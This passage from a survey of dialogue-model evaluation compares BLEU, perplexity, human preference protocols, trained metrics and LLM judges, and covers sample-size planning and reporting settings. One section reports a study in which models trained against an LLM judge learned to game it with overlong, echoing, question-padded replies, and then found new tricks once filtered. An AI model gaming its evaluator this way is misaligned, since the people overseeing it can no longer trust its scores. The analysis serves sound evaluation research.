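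The right word also fell in the models' rankings, so the change is not just a matter of confidence. In another test, the models had to guess the last word of a story passage, and the researchers counted how many wrong words each model ranked above the right one. This count depends only on the order of the probabilities. It rose from 7.6 to 10.0 for the Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the one with 70 billion.

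The same models became much better at predicting their own text. While generating text, a preference-trained model gave its top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for base models. Preference training would therefore improve generated perplexity while worsening perplexity on human text. Li, Shi and colleagues argue that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable, because writing a long, coherent answer requires a model to commit to a plan, while predicting human text requires it to assign probability to everything people might say.

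Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, provides newer evidence, though from fiction. Each of 28 models read part of a published short story, and Sui compared the perplexity it gave to the author's next sentence with the perplexity of a sentence it wrote itself. For stories from *The New Yorker*, the first was this many times the second:

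| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.90 | 8.82 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.95 | 7.98 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.07 | 7.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.55 | 3.76 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 3.21 | 3.16 |

The perplexity ratio can grow because human text has become harder to predict, because the model's own text has become easier to predict, or both. Sui also gives the ratio of the two log-probabilities, so these causes can be roughly separated. For the base version of OLMo 3 7B, the negative log-probability per token of the human-written sentence is 2.20 times that of the model's own. The perplexity ratio of 3.95 means that it is also ln 3.95, or 1.37 nats, higher. The two values are therefore about 2.5 and 1.1 nats, which gives a perplexity on human text of about 12. The same calculation gives about 20 for the instruction-tuned version, which suggests that the human text did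 become harder to predict, although the published ratios are medians and needn't fit together exactly. For Mistral Small 24B, it gives about 9 both before and after tuning.

Perplexity on human text therefore doesn't have to rise much when developers turn a base model into an assistant. The increase depends on the training recipe, and recipes also differ in their data and in how much ordinary fine-tuning comes before any preference training. Neither study isolates the preference stage or includes human ratings of conversations. They show that perplexity usually rises after this kind of training, but not how much better or worse the models are to talk to.

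### The results together

The table compares the main experiments. Each arrow points from the baseline to the model with the new objective, and a dash marks a missing result.

| Change in training | Overlap score | Perplexity | People's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on overused words, weight 1 | F1 0.199 → 0.200 | 11.4 → 11.4 | not significant |
| Same, weight 10 | F1 0.199 → 0.201 | 11.4 → 11.9 | new model |
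| Same, weight 100 | F1 0.199 → 0.190 | 11.4 → 12.5 | new model |
| Same, weight 1,000 | F1 0.199 → 0.174 | 11.4 → 14.4 | not significant |
| Penalty on repetition (long answers) | F1 0.130 → 0.183 | 21.0 → 21.4 | new model |
| Penalty on contradictions | – | 11.4 → 11.9 | – |
| Mutual information → reinforcement learning | BLEU 1.44 → 1.28 | – | new model for conversations, not significant for single replies |
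| Label smoothing of 0.1 (translation) | BLEU 25.3 → 25.8 | 4.67 → 4.92 | – |
| Label smoothing (DailyDialog) | BLEU-2 7.56 → 7.98 | – | new model, indirectly |
| AdaLabel (DailyDialog) | BLEU-2 7.56 → 17.42 | – | new model |
| Latent variable added to HRED | – | – | new model |
| Base model → preference-trained | – | higher on all nine collections | – |

Only the experiments on overused words and on repetition have results in all three columns. Both come from the same laboratory and use the same pretrained network. In three of their comparisons, people clearly preferred one model over the other. The preferred model had worse perplexity in all three and worse F1 in one.

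Two of those three differences may be too small to count. Perplexity rose by 2% for the repetition penalty and by 4% for the weight of 10, and Li, Roller and colleagues don't report how much it varies between training runs. If we count both as ties, the weight of 100, with a rise of 10%, would be the only firm reversal. But for someone choosing between the models, a tie would be nearly as unhelpful as a reversed ranking, because both of those changes were real improvements.

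The table also can't show how often the scores misrank models, because it is not a representative sample of training objectives. Researchers who invent an objective are more likely to publish it if people like the result. If a penalty raises perplexity and also makes the chatbot worse, they will probably abandon it before paying for human judges, and the table will be missing a case where perplexity was right.

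## How well human ratings and automated judges serve as a common scale

People can judge the replies of any dialogue model, whatever its training objective. *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) used human choices to compare seven chatbots on PersonaChat. The Polyencoder, a retrieval model that perplexity could not have ranked, did best. It won between 53% and 69% of the votes against each of the five models that write their own replies. But the results depend on what the raters see and which question they answer. Automated judges cost less but add errors of their own.

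### Ways of asking people

In the cheapest method, a rater judges one reply to a recorded conversation. In a live chat, a person talks to the model and then rates it, typically from 1 to 5. Live chats can expose faults that build up over several turns, but people use the scale differently, and the first chatbot they talk to affects how they rate the next. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* found that live-chat scores also depended heavily on the day they were collected, so all the models in the study had to be tested at the same time.

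In ACUTE-Eval, workers choose between two models instead of rating them. Researchers first collect conversations between people and each model. A worker then reads two conversations side by side, one from each model, and picks a speaker in answer to a fixed question. Researchers also include a control comparison between a person and a weak chatbot, and exclude workers who choose the chatbot. Because the conversations can be reused, researchers can later compare a new model with an old one without running the old one again.

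Li, Weston and Roller chose their questions by testing how often workers gave the same answer. Workers agreed 70% of the time on "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?" and 87% of the time on the best wording of the question about interest. Each figure comes from roughly 20 answers about one hand-picked pair of conversations, so even this gap could be due to chance.

The ACUTE-Eval paper describes its method as more sensitive than ratings, but its results are mixed. On Wizard of Wikipedia, ACUTE-Eval found significant differences in 8 of 10 pairs, compared with 6 for ratings. On PersonaChat, when judges were asked which speaker was more engaging, it found significant differences in only 3 of 9 pairs, compared with 5 for ratings. It found them in all 9 pairs when the conversations were self-chats, in which each model talks to a copy of itself.

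Self-chats take less human effort because nobody has to talk to the models, but they can distort a comparison. In conversations with people, Lost in Conversation beat Hugging Face's chatbot by 54% to 46%. In self-chats it won by 81% to 19%, because Hugging Face's chatbot quickly degenerates when it talks to itself. That chatbot fell from fourth of the seven to last, while the other six kept their order. Roller and colleagues used self-chats to choose some of BlenderBot's settings and conversations with people for the final tests.

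### Five protocols on the same models

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* most directly tests whether the method of collecting human ratings matters. It compares the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot with three variants: the same model without a minimum reply length, a version with 90 million parameters, and the Reddit model before fine-tuning. Workers chose between two models or rated one at a time, either after every turn or for a whole conversation. When they chose at every turn, the chosen reply became part of the conversation. The table gives the full model's win rate on the preference question.

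| Protocol | No minimum length | 90 million parameters | No fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice at every turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Choice between conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Choice between self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Rating of every turn | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Rating of the whole conversation | 58% | 60% | 71% |

People strongly prefer the model with a minimum reply length when they compare models side by side, but the minimum makes little difference when they rate one model at a time. Workers who rated single turns approved of 70% of the full model's replies and 71% of those from the version without a minimum length. The researchers suggest that a side-by-side view makes the difference in length obvious. Someone using a chatbot normally sees one reply, so single-model ratings may be closer to ordinary use, even though they separate the models less.

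The effect of fine-tuning is clearest when raters choose between replies at every turn, probably because a reply that doesn't fit is most obvious to the person who just wrote the message. The 93% is partly due to the scoring, which counts a whole conversation as a win for the model that won more of its turns. The share of individual turns won was 82%. Each figure in the top row comes from only about 40 conversations, too few to distinguish 49% from 56% in the model-size column.

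The researchers expected the full model to be better, so they counted a higher win rate as a sign of a more sensitive protocol. This is risky because a protocol that exaggerates people's liking for long replies would look more sensitive than one that measures it correctly. Also, none of the three comparisons isolates a change in training objective. Judging a repetition penalty, for instance, probably requires whole conversations, because when workers choose a reply at every turn, both models continue from the chosen replies and a repetitive model is less exposed to its own repetitions.

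### What raters disagree about

Workers in the same study who preferred the longer replies explained their choice with words such as "detailed", while those who preferred the shorter ones wrote "simple", "short" and "direct". When the two models differed only in size, many workers mentioned hiking, beaches or dogs in their reasons. They were partly choosing a topic they liked, which adds noise to a comparison of models.

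The results also depended on the stage of the conversation. The larger BlenderBot won only 26% of first turns against the smaller one, perhaps because it was less likely to open with "Hi" or "Hello". Ratings of later turns predicted the final rating better than ratings of earlier turns, so a chatbot that starts badly and improves may get a higher final rating than one that starts well and gets worse.

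Expert raters disagree too. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025), in *MEDAL*, had language specialists check 600 conversations for eight kinds of fault and rate their overall quality. Four of the six languages had two raters each. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, came out as follows:

| What the specialists judged | Agreement, lowest to highest language |
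|---|---|
| False statements | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| Lack of empathy | 0.39 to 0.54 |
| Repetition | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| Overall quality | 0.26 to 0.47 |

Several of the specialists said afterwards that their disagreements came from personal opinion. Better instructions would therefore not remove every disagreement, and researchers need many raters to estimate what people in general prefer.

### ADEM and RUBER

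Before large language models, researchers trained smaller networks to replace the raters. ADEM, from Lowe and colleagues, turns the conversation, the reference reply and the model's reply into vectors c, r and r̂, using a recurrent network that first learned to predict Twitter replies. It then calculates

score = (cᵀMr̂ + rᵀNr̂ − α) / β

The first term measures how well the reply fits the conversation, and the second measures how close it is to the reference reply. Training adjusts the matrices M and N so that the scores match human ratings, and the constants α and β put the initial scores between 1 and 5. Training used 2,872 of the 4,104 rated replies.

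On 616 held-out replies, ADEM's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with the human ratings, far above BLEU's. Its average scores for the four sources of replies had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with people's. But ADEM had trained on replies from all four sources, so it could have done this partly by recognizing each source's style. When Lowe and colleagues left one source out of training and tested ADEM only on that source, the Spearman correlation averaged 0.15, and it was 0.03 when the Dual Encoder was left out. Some drop is natural, because replies from a single source vary less in quality. Even so, ADEM did badly on sources it had not seen in training, and a model trained with a new objective would be such a source.

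Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, gave it altered versions of Twitter replies that people had rated at least 4 out of 5 on average:

| Reply given to ADEM | Average score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The original human reply | 2.75 |
| The same words in reverse order | 2.75 |
| The same words jumbled | 2.73 |
| The conversation so far, repeated back | 3.03 |
| "fantastic! how are you?" every time | 3.18 |

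ADEM's scores for the original replies had a standard deviation of 0.34, and nearly all of them were close to the middle of the scale. Sai and colleagues attribute part of the problem to ADEM's formula, in which the score for a given conversation and reference reply is a linear function of r̂, the vector representing the reply being scored. If two good replies both score 4, any reply whose vector lies on the line between theirs must also score 4, however bad it is.

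*RUBER* (Tao, Mou and colleagues, 2018) evaluates replies without human ratings, using two scores. One compares the word vectors of the reply with those of the reference reply. The other comes from a network trained to score the true reply to a message above a random one. RUBER rescales both to run from 0 to 1 and combines them, for instance by averaging.

Nine volunteers rated 300 replies from a Chinese retrieval system, and RUBER's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.46 with the volunteers' average ratings. Tao and colleagues call this close to human, because two volunteers correlated at 0.49 on average. But the average of nine people's ratings is much less noisy than one person's. If any two volunteers correlate at 0.49, one volunteer should correlate at about 0.66 with the average of the other eight, which is a fairer target for RUBER.

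For a system that writes its own replies, the correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.36 when RUBER scored another dataset without retraining. The two systems were also analyzed separately, so the results don't show whether RUBER can rank one system against another. Its rankings of retrieval models are doubtful because many of these models are trained the same way as half of RUBER, so it may make the same mistakes and favor the replies they pick.

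### How well LLM judges agree with people

An LLM judge needs no special training. Researchers give a large language model the conversation, a list of qualities and a scale, and ask for a score. Alternatively, they show it two replies and ask which is better. The baseline judge for DSTC12, a 2025 competition in dialogue evaluation, was instructed to consider only the chatbot's messages and score them from 1 to 5 on each of ten qualities.

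In *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), students talked to six chatbots for about 15 turns and then rated them, giving 120 test conversations. Entrants' automated judges could use only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. The baseline judge, Llama 3 with 8 billion, beat both competing teams. Its scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.168 with the students' ratings across the ten qualities, ignoring minus signs. The correlations for trust, skill and proactivity were slightly negative, and counting them as negative lowers the average to 0.12. The judge did better on overall quality, at 0.38.

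*On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2024) reported that GPT-4, a larger judge, struggled to detect real faults in conversations written by language models. *MEDAL*, by the same three researchers, tested 12 judges on the conversations that the language specialists had rated. Correlations with the specialists' ratings of overall quality ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-V3 to 0.475 for OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 at 0.46. The judges were good at recognizing conversations without faults but much worse at detecting missing empathy or common sense, where even the best had F1 scores below 0.4. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer and may do better.

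Other studies report agreement ranging from none to almost perfect. *MirrorBench* (2026) tests how human-like simulated users seem, *MultiTalk* (2026) covers spoken conversations with several participants, and *StoryMI* (2026) covers therapeutic dialogues.

| What people and the judge rated | Judge | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Students' chats, overall quality | Llama 3 8B | 0.38 |
| *MEDAL* conversations, overall quality | o3 | 0.475 |
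| Simulated users, human-likeness | Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.53 to 0.70 |
| Spoken group conversations, several qualities | Gemma 4 31B | about 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Therapeutic dialogues, depth and progress | LLM judges | 0.33 and 0.36 |
| Therapeutic dialogues, coherence, naturalness and empathy | LLM judges | below 0.10 |

*Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) also reports very high correlations between people and LLM judges.

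The choice of conversations probably explains some of the range. *MultiTalk* pooled 20 samples from each of five models, and if those models differ widely, a judge can get a high correlation just by separating weak models from strong ones. The quality being rated also matters. The therapeutic dialogues suggest that judges are better at rating whether a conversation moves forward than whether it sounds natural. Noisy human ratings can't explain all of the judges' failures on these dialogues. People agreed closely on whether the dialogues followed the therapeutic method, with a kappa of 0.79, but the judges' scores for it had almost no correlation with theirs.

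In DSTC12, every automatic evaluator favored Mistral's chatbot compared with the student raters, who ranked it significantly lower. The evaluators included prompted language models and small networks trained on human ratings, so different designs led to the same mistake. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. *MindEval* (2025), a test of mental-health support, found that Claude, GPT and Gemini generally agreed more with one another than with people.

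### Length, position and style

Reply length affects both human ratings and LLM judges' scores. Lowe and colleagues balanced ADEM's training examples by length so that it couldn't simply learn the Twitter raters' preference for shorter replies. An LLM judge's length preference comes from its own training.

A judge that compares two texts may also favor the one in a particular position. The usual precaution is to run each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. Mendonça and colleagues did this in *MEDAL* when they had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare native conversations with translated ones. They counted a win only if the same version won both times, so a judge that always picked the first text would produce only ties. Human readers can have the same bias, so Li, Weston and Roller also compared a model with itself, and the votes split almost evenly.

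Judges might also prefer text that resembles their own. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) checked for this by comparing GPT-4o's scores with human ratings on 70 conversations about emotionally and ethically sensitive subjects. The gap between GPT-4o's scores and the human ratings was about the same for its own replies as for those of other models. This is some evidence that GPT-4o doesn't favor its own text, but a sample of 70 conversations spread over several models could easily miss a moderate preference.

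### Models trained against a judge

As with BLEU, training a model on a judge's scores gives it an unfair advantage in comparisons that use the same judge. Suppose a judge measures quality on a ten-point scale but adds half a point for every ten words. One model writes 10-word replies of quality 7 and scores 7.5. Another, trained on the judge's scores, has learned to write 60-word replies of quality 6 and scores 9. A second judge with the same bias toward length would also rank the worse model higher.

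In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained copies of a small Qwen model on DailyDialog in different ways. Two copies used reinforcement learning, with an LLM judge scoring how closely each reply matched the real one in meaning and information. One of these two wrote out its reasoning before replying. A third copy had ordinary maximum-likelihood training, and a fourth learned to produce reasoning that made the real reply more probable. Two people then compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones, without knowing which were which.

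| Training | Average log-probability of human replies | Wins against the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Maximum likelihood | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Reasoning rewarded for predicting the real reply | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Judge, without reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it, but people never preferred the models' replies. The models had learned to write very long replies, repeat what the other speaker had said and add needless questions. Some offered several alternative replies in parentheses. When the researchers filtered out the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, the models learned other tricks.

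The judge had seemed reasonable before training. Its scores for similarity and completeness correlated above 0.5 with those of Claude Opus 4.5, whose scores also correlated above 0.5 with human ratings. But these checks used ordinary replies, and training then produced replies unlike any of them. Gandhi and colleagues found that the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, so a stronger judge that played no part in training is better for the comparison. It is still not neutral if it shares some of the training judge's biases.

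Perplexity would have worked well here, since the ranking by log-probability matched the human ranking, apart from the tie at the bottom. But the goal was to imitate ordinary human conversation, and the judge-trained models failed so badly that almost any sensible measure would have ranked them last.

### Telling close models apart

The number of human judgments needed rises steeply as two models get closer in quality. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, evaluators need to make about 30 independent choices if they truly prefer one model 75% of the time, about 190 if they prefer it 60% of the time, and about 780 at 55%. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* reports an average of 324 choices between whole conversations in about six hours of work. At that rate, 780 choices would take roughly 15 hours, so this method can separate fairly close models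 with a reasonable amount of work.

Ratings of whole conversations can do this too, but researchers often collect too few. In the same study, the larger BlenderBot averaged 4.19 and the smaller one averaged 3.97. With a standard deviation of about 1, confirming a gap that size would take around 320 ratings of each model, but the study averaged 68.

ADEM and RUBER are suitable at most for comparing models that differ widely in quality. ADEM's scores bunch together even when the replies differ greatly in quality, and neither metric has been shown to rank unseen systems reliably.

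LLM judges can rank models more reliably when the models differ widely in quality. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, the ranking of stronger and weaker models was much the same whether the judge was GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5. Models of similar quality are harder to rank, partly because judges give so many top marks. In *MEDAL*, before the researchers picked out a more varied sample, GPT-4.1 gave the highest rating to more than 80% of the conversations in every language except German. Using more conversations can reduce the random error in a judge's average scores, but not a consistent preference for one model's style. If DSTC12 had used ten thousand conversations instead of 120, the evaluators would probably still have favored Mistral's chatbot, with a narrower margin of error.

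## Carrying out and reporting a comparison

Suppose a research team has three chatbots built from the same base model. The baseline was trained with maximum likelihood on 100,000 human conversations. The unlikelihood model had the same training plus a penalty on words it had already used. The preference model started as a copy of the baseline and was then trained on 20,000 pairs of replies in which people had marked the better one. The team wants to know whether either new model is better to talk to than the baseline. This example and its results are invented, but the calculations apply to real comparisons.

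### State the claim first

The team first writes down which quality it expects to improve, because a change in training can help one quality and harm another. Lin, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *MoEL*, trained three small Transformers on EmpatheticDialogues. The first had ordinary training, the second had an extra loss for recognizing the speaker's emotion, and the third, MoEL, had both the extra loss and a separate decoder for each emotion. Three workers rated each of 100 replies per model from 1 to 5.

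| Source of replies | BLEU (0 to 100) | Empathy | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.02 | 3.32 | 3.47 | 3.52 |
| Extra emotion loss | 2.92 | 3.36 | 3.57 | 3.31 |
| MoEL | 2.90 | 3.44 | 3.70 | 3.47 |
| People | – | 3.93 | 3.93 | 3.35 |

Adding the extra loss alone raised relevance and lowered fluency, so whether it makes replies "better" depends on the quality being judged. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, especially the 0.04 gap in empathy. Of the three models, MoEL has the lowest BLEU but the best empathy and relevance.

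The invented team expects people to prefer a long conversation with either new model to one with the baseline, and expects the unlikelihood model to repeat itself less.

The team also has to decide whether its claims are about the finished models or the training objectives. The preference model learned from 20,000 pairs that the baseline never saw, so a win could come from the extra data. To attribute a win to the objective, the team would need a fourth model trained by maximum likelihood on only the preferred replies. It would also need several training runs per objective, because chance differences between runs can be as large as the objective's effect.

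### Tune the decoding of every model

The team tries the same twelve decoding settings on each model. These are beam search and two kinds of sampling, each with and without a minimum reply length and with and without a rule against repeated phrases. The team then picks the best setting for each model through a small human comparison on practice conversations. BLEU would be a poor way to choose, because overlap scores tend to favor greedy decoding. The final test uses new conversations, because the best of twelve noisy results is partly luck.

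Using identical decoding settings for all three models may not make the comparison fairer. Preference training often makes a model put most of its probability on one next token, so a lower temperature that greatly improves the baseline might hardly affect the preference-trained model.

The rule against repeated phrases matters most for the unlikelihood model. Suppose the baseline repeats 9% of its three-word sequences without the rule and 5% with it. If the team left the rule out, it would credit unlikelihood training with an improvement that a simple change in decoding could also produce.

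### Measure what the added term targets

Next, the team measures repetition directly, as the share of three-word sequences in a chatbot's turns that the chatbot has already used in the same conversation. The team measures this in conversations the models produce, and also measures it for people. People repeat 3% of their three-word sequences, so the goal is 3%, not zero. A model can pass this test by repeating a remark in different words, so the team also reads a sample of conversations.

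Other terms added to the training objective need other measures. For a penalty on contradictions, readers can mark the turns that conflict with something the chatbot said earlier. For a penalty on common words, researchers can compare the share of such words in the model's replies with the share in people's. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring diversity with Distinct-n, the number of different n-grams divided by the total number of n-grams. Distinct-n falls as a text gets longer because common words recur, so the samples should be the same length.

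A comparison should also check for side effects. Dinan and colleagues called for measures of repetition, consistency and the balance between asking and answering questions. Counting question marks is an easy first step towards measuring that balance.

### Let people choose between the models

These counts can't show whether people would rather talk to one model than another, so the main result comes from people choosing between paired conversations. As a cheaper minimum for dialogue papers, Yang and colleagues suggest using an LLM judge for most qualities and human evaluation at least for safety. Relying on an LLM judge is riskier when one of the models had preference training, because that model may have learned habits that the judge rates highly and people don't.

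The number of choices needed depends on statistical power, the probability that a test will detect a real difference. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two dialogue systems, one of which 65% of people prefer. A sample of 100 people has more than an 80% chance of producing a significant result, but a sample of 25 has only about a 30% chance. With 25 people, the result is significant only if at least 18 choose the same system, so any study of that size that detects the preference will overstate it as 72% or more.

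Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for planning. If a share 0.5 + δ of people prefer one model, the number of independent choices needed is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²)

For the usual 5% significance level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power z₂ is 0.84, and for 90% power it is 1.28. Halving δ quadruples the number of choices:

| True preference | Choices needed for 80% power | For 90% power |
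|---|---|---|
| 65% | 87 | 117 |
| 60% | 196 | 263 |
| 55% | 785 | 1,051 |
| 52% | about 4,900 | about 6,600 |

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether LLM judges favor their own medical answers, did this calculation in advance. It needed about 114 observations to detect a 65% win rate with 90% power, close to the 117 in the table.

The hypothetical team decides that a preference below 60% would not justify the cost of the new training. It is making two comparisons with the baseline, so it halves the significance level for each one, to 2.5%, which raises the number of choices needed for each from 196 to 238. The formula leaves out ties, so if raters call a fifth of the pairs a tie, the team needs about 300 pairs per comparison.

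Ties can be much more common than that. Lin and colleagues also had three workers choose between replies from MoEL and each of the other models for 100 conversations. The comparison with the ordinary Transformer produced 44% ties, and MoEL won 67% of the remaining votes. MoEL won 53% of the votes that weren't ties against the model with only the emotion loss. Confirming a preference that small would take about 2,400 independent votes, and the study had 208.

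It is safer to base the main study's sample size on the smallest preference that would matter than on a small pilot. Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 choices. In his example, a model wins 56% of 50 choices, which implies that the main study needs about 731 choices for 90% power. But 28 wins out of 50 are compatible with a true preference anywhere from about 42% to 70%, and at 70% only 66 choices would be enough. A pilot that small is still useful for finding confusing instructions and estimating the share of ties.

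### Repeated judgments are worth less

The formula assumes independent choices. To save money, the team could collect 100 pairs of conversations and show each pair to three raters, but this would give less information than 300 independent choices. If one chatbot happened to say something silly, all three raters would probably vote against it.

The loss depends on the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the variation in votes that comes from differences between the pairs. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains the resulting increase in variance, called the design effect. With m votes per pair it is

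design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.3, collecting three votes on each of 100 pairs gives a design effect of 1.6. The 300 votes then give about as much information as 188 independent ones, and the confidence interval is 26% wider than it would be with 300 independent votes. Each additional rater helps less, and however many people judge the same 100 pairs, their votes can never give more information than 333 (100/0.3) independent ones.

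The same applies to raters who vote many times, because each has personal tastes. If 15 people judge 20 pairs each and ρ for raters is 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so their 300 votes are equivalent to about 154 independent ones. Repeated answers from one LLM judge can add even less information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models checked the same answers ten times each. At the median design effect, ten ratings were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

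*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for related test questions, and they can correct for one kind of grouping among votes. The correction leaves the standard error unchanged if votes within a group are unrelated, and treats each group as a single observation if its votes always agree. When votes are grouped by both rater and conversation, Card and colleagues recommend mixed-effects models, which estimate the variation between raters and between conversations. But Lee found that allowing for grouping made almost no difference on Chatbot Arena, where very few votes share a prompt.

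The invented team avoids the problem by having each rater vote once and using each conversation once per comparison. After removing 60 ties from each comparison, it has these results:

| Invented results | Baseline | Unlikelihood | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 (0 to 100) | 6.1 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Perplexity | 12.0 | 12.6 | 17.5 |
| Repeated three-word sequences | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| Chosen over the baseline | – | 130 of 240 (54%) | 151 of 240 (63%) |

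People prefer the preference model to the baseline, with an interval of about 56% to 70% at the stricter significance level. The unlikelihood model repeats itself less, but its interval runs from about 47% to 61%, so people may like it slightly less than the baseline or clearly more. Lee advises researchers to call such a comparison underpowered instead of treating the models as equal. The team can't say that the preference model beats the unlikelihood model, because nobody compared them directly.

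### What the two scores are still good for

BLEU and perplexity both rank the preference model last, although people chose it over the baseline. The team can still report both scores if it explains what they are for.

Perplexity is useful for following a single training run, where a rise on held-out conversations is often the first sign of overfitting. It can also compare models that share an objective and a tokenizer, such as two sizes of the baseline. Across objectives, it measures how far an added term has moved a model from human text. The preference model's perplexity of 17.5 is 0.38 nats per token worse than the baseline's 12.0, so it gives a typical 12-token human reply about 1/90 of the probability that the baseline does. The team should report this as a description of the model, since people evidently don't mind the change.

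Kang and colleagues use perplexity in this way and add MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 that compares a collection of model replies with a collection of human ones. It groups the replies into clusters of similar text and compares the share of each collection that falls in each cluster. MAUVE needs only the replies, so it also works for models without a usable likelihood.

BLEU can help detect broken output. If the baseline's BLEU-2 fell from 6.1 to 0.4 after a software update, the model would probably be writing empty replies, using the wrong language or printing stray formatting. A fall to 5.8 would be no reason for concern.

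BLEU can also be a reasonable score for tasks with few acceptable replies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises using it only when outputs vary little and several diverse references are available. Even then, someone should read a sample of the low-scoring replies, because some may be acceptable. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) tested systems that put a specified message into words. Two acceptable outputs, "Do you like to cook fish?" and "Hello!", got very low BLEU scores.

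### Why agreement between the scores is not confirmation

When a new model's scores differ from the baseline's, each of the four possible patterns has an innocent explanation and a worrying one:

| BLEU | Perplexity | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | The model has learned more about how people converse | Test conversations leaked into the training data, or the model has learned the dataset's stock phrases |
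| Better | Worse | The model is less certain but still ranks good words first, as can happen with label smoothing | The model gives nearly everyone the same bland reply |
| Worse | Better | The model covers a wider range of human replies, so its own reply matches the recorded one less often | Faulty decoding spoils the replies of a good model |
| Worse | Worse | The added term favors replies that people like but seldom write | The added term has damaged the model |

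The first and last rows are the easiest to misread because the two scores agree. Both scores compare the model with the same recorded replies, so they can be wrong for the same reason. If people in the test data often answer carelessly, a model that learns to answer more carefully may do worse on both. The invented preference model belongs in the last row, and only the human choices show that its low scores don't reflect worse replies.

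Averaging the two scores doesn't settle which model is better, because no particular weighting is justified. Suppose model X has a BLEU of 8 and a perplexity of 16, while model Y has 6 and 12, so X is better on BLEU and Y on perplexity. If the combined score is BLEU minus w times perplexity, X ranks first when w is below 0.5 and Y ranks first when it is above. Rescaling each score by its spread across the table still sets w implicitly, and adding an unrelated third model could then change the spreads enough to reverse the order of X and Y. Human ratings could help choose a sensible weight, but a team that has those ratings can use them to compare the models directly.

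### Settings to report

BLEU scores from two papers are comparable only if the papers calculated them in the same way. A paper should state:

- the longest n-gram counted, as in BLEU-2 or BLEU-4
- the smoothing method, and the name and version of the software
- the tokenizer, and whether capital letters count
- the number of reference replies, and who wrote them
- whether the score pools n-gram counts over the test set or averages the scores of single replies
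- the decoding settings that produced the replies

Pooling word counts across replies can give a very different score from averaging the replies' individual scores. Suppose one reply has two words, both of which match the reference, and another has eight words, none of which match. The average of their word precisions is 50%, but the pooled precision is 2 out of 10, or 20%. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (2024) found that only 10 of 341 translation papers using BLEU said which method they used.

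The software version can also change a BLEU score. According to *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (2021), some older versions of NLTK, a popular language-processing library, ignored zeros when calculating BLEU without smoothing. A reply with no matching four-word sequence could therefore get a positive BLEU-4 score instead of the correct score of zero.

*A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018) warns that scores are comparable only if the reference texts were processed the same way, and that many papers don't state whether scoring is case-sensitive. Replacing rare words in the references with an "unknown" token can inflate the score, because a model's "unknown" tokens may match them. *CoTK* (2020), an evaluation toolkit, prevents this by never counting such matches. It also joins each model's tokens back into text and retokenizes all the texts with one tokenizer,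 so that models with different vocabularies are treated the same way.

*Another Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2018) is a good example of clear reporting. It used BLEU-1 and BLEU-2 over the whole test set, added 0.1 to zero counts and named its tokenizer. It also explained that it left out BLEU-4 because those scores were typically below 2 out of 100 and changed with the random starting point of training.

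For perplexity, a paper should state:

- whether the text is human replies or the model's own output, and which model assigned the probabilities
- whether the figure is exact or comes from a likelihood bound, and how many samples the bound used
- the tokenizer, along with a per-character or per-byte figure if tokenizers differ
- whether the average includes the token that marks the end of a reply
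- confirmation that the figure leaves out every added training term

Including the end marker changes perplexity most for short replies. If a five-word reply has a perplexity of 20 without the marker and the model gives the marker a probability of 0.8, including it lowers the perplexity to 20^(5/6) × 1.25^(1/6), or about 12.6.

### What published papers do

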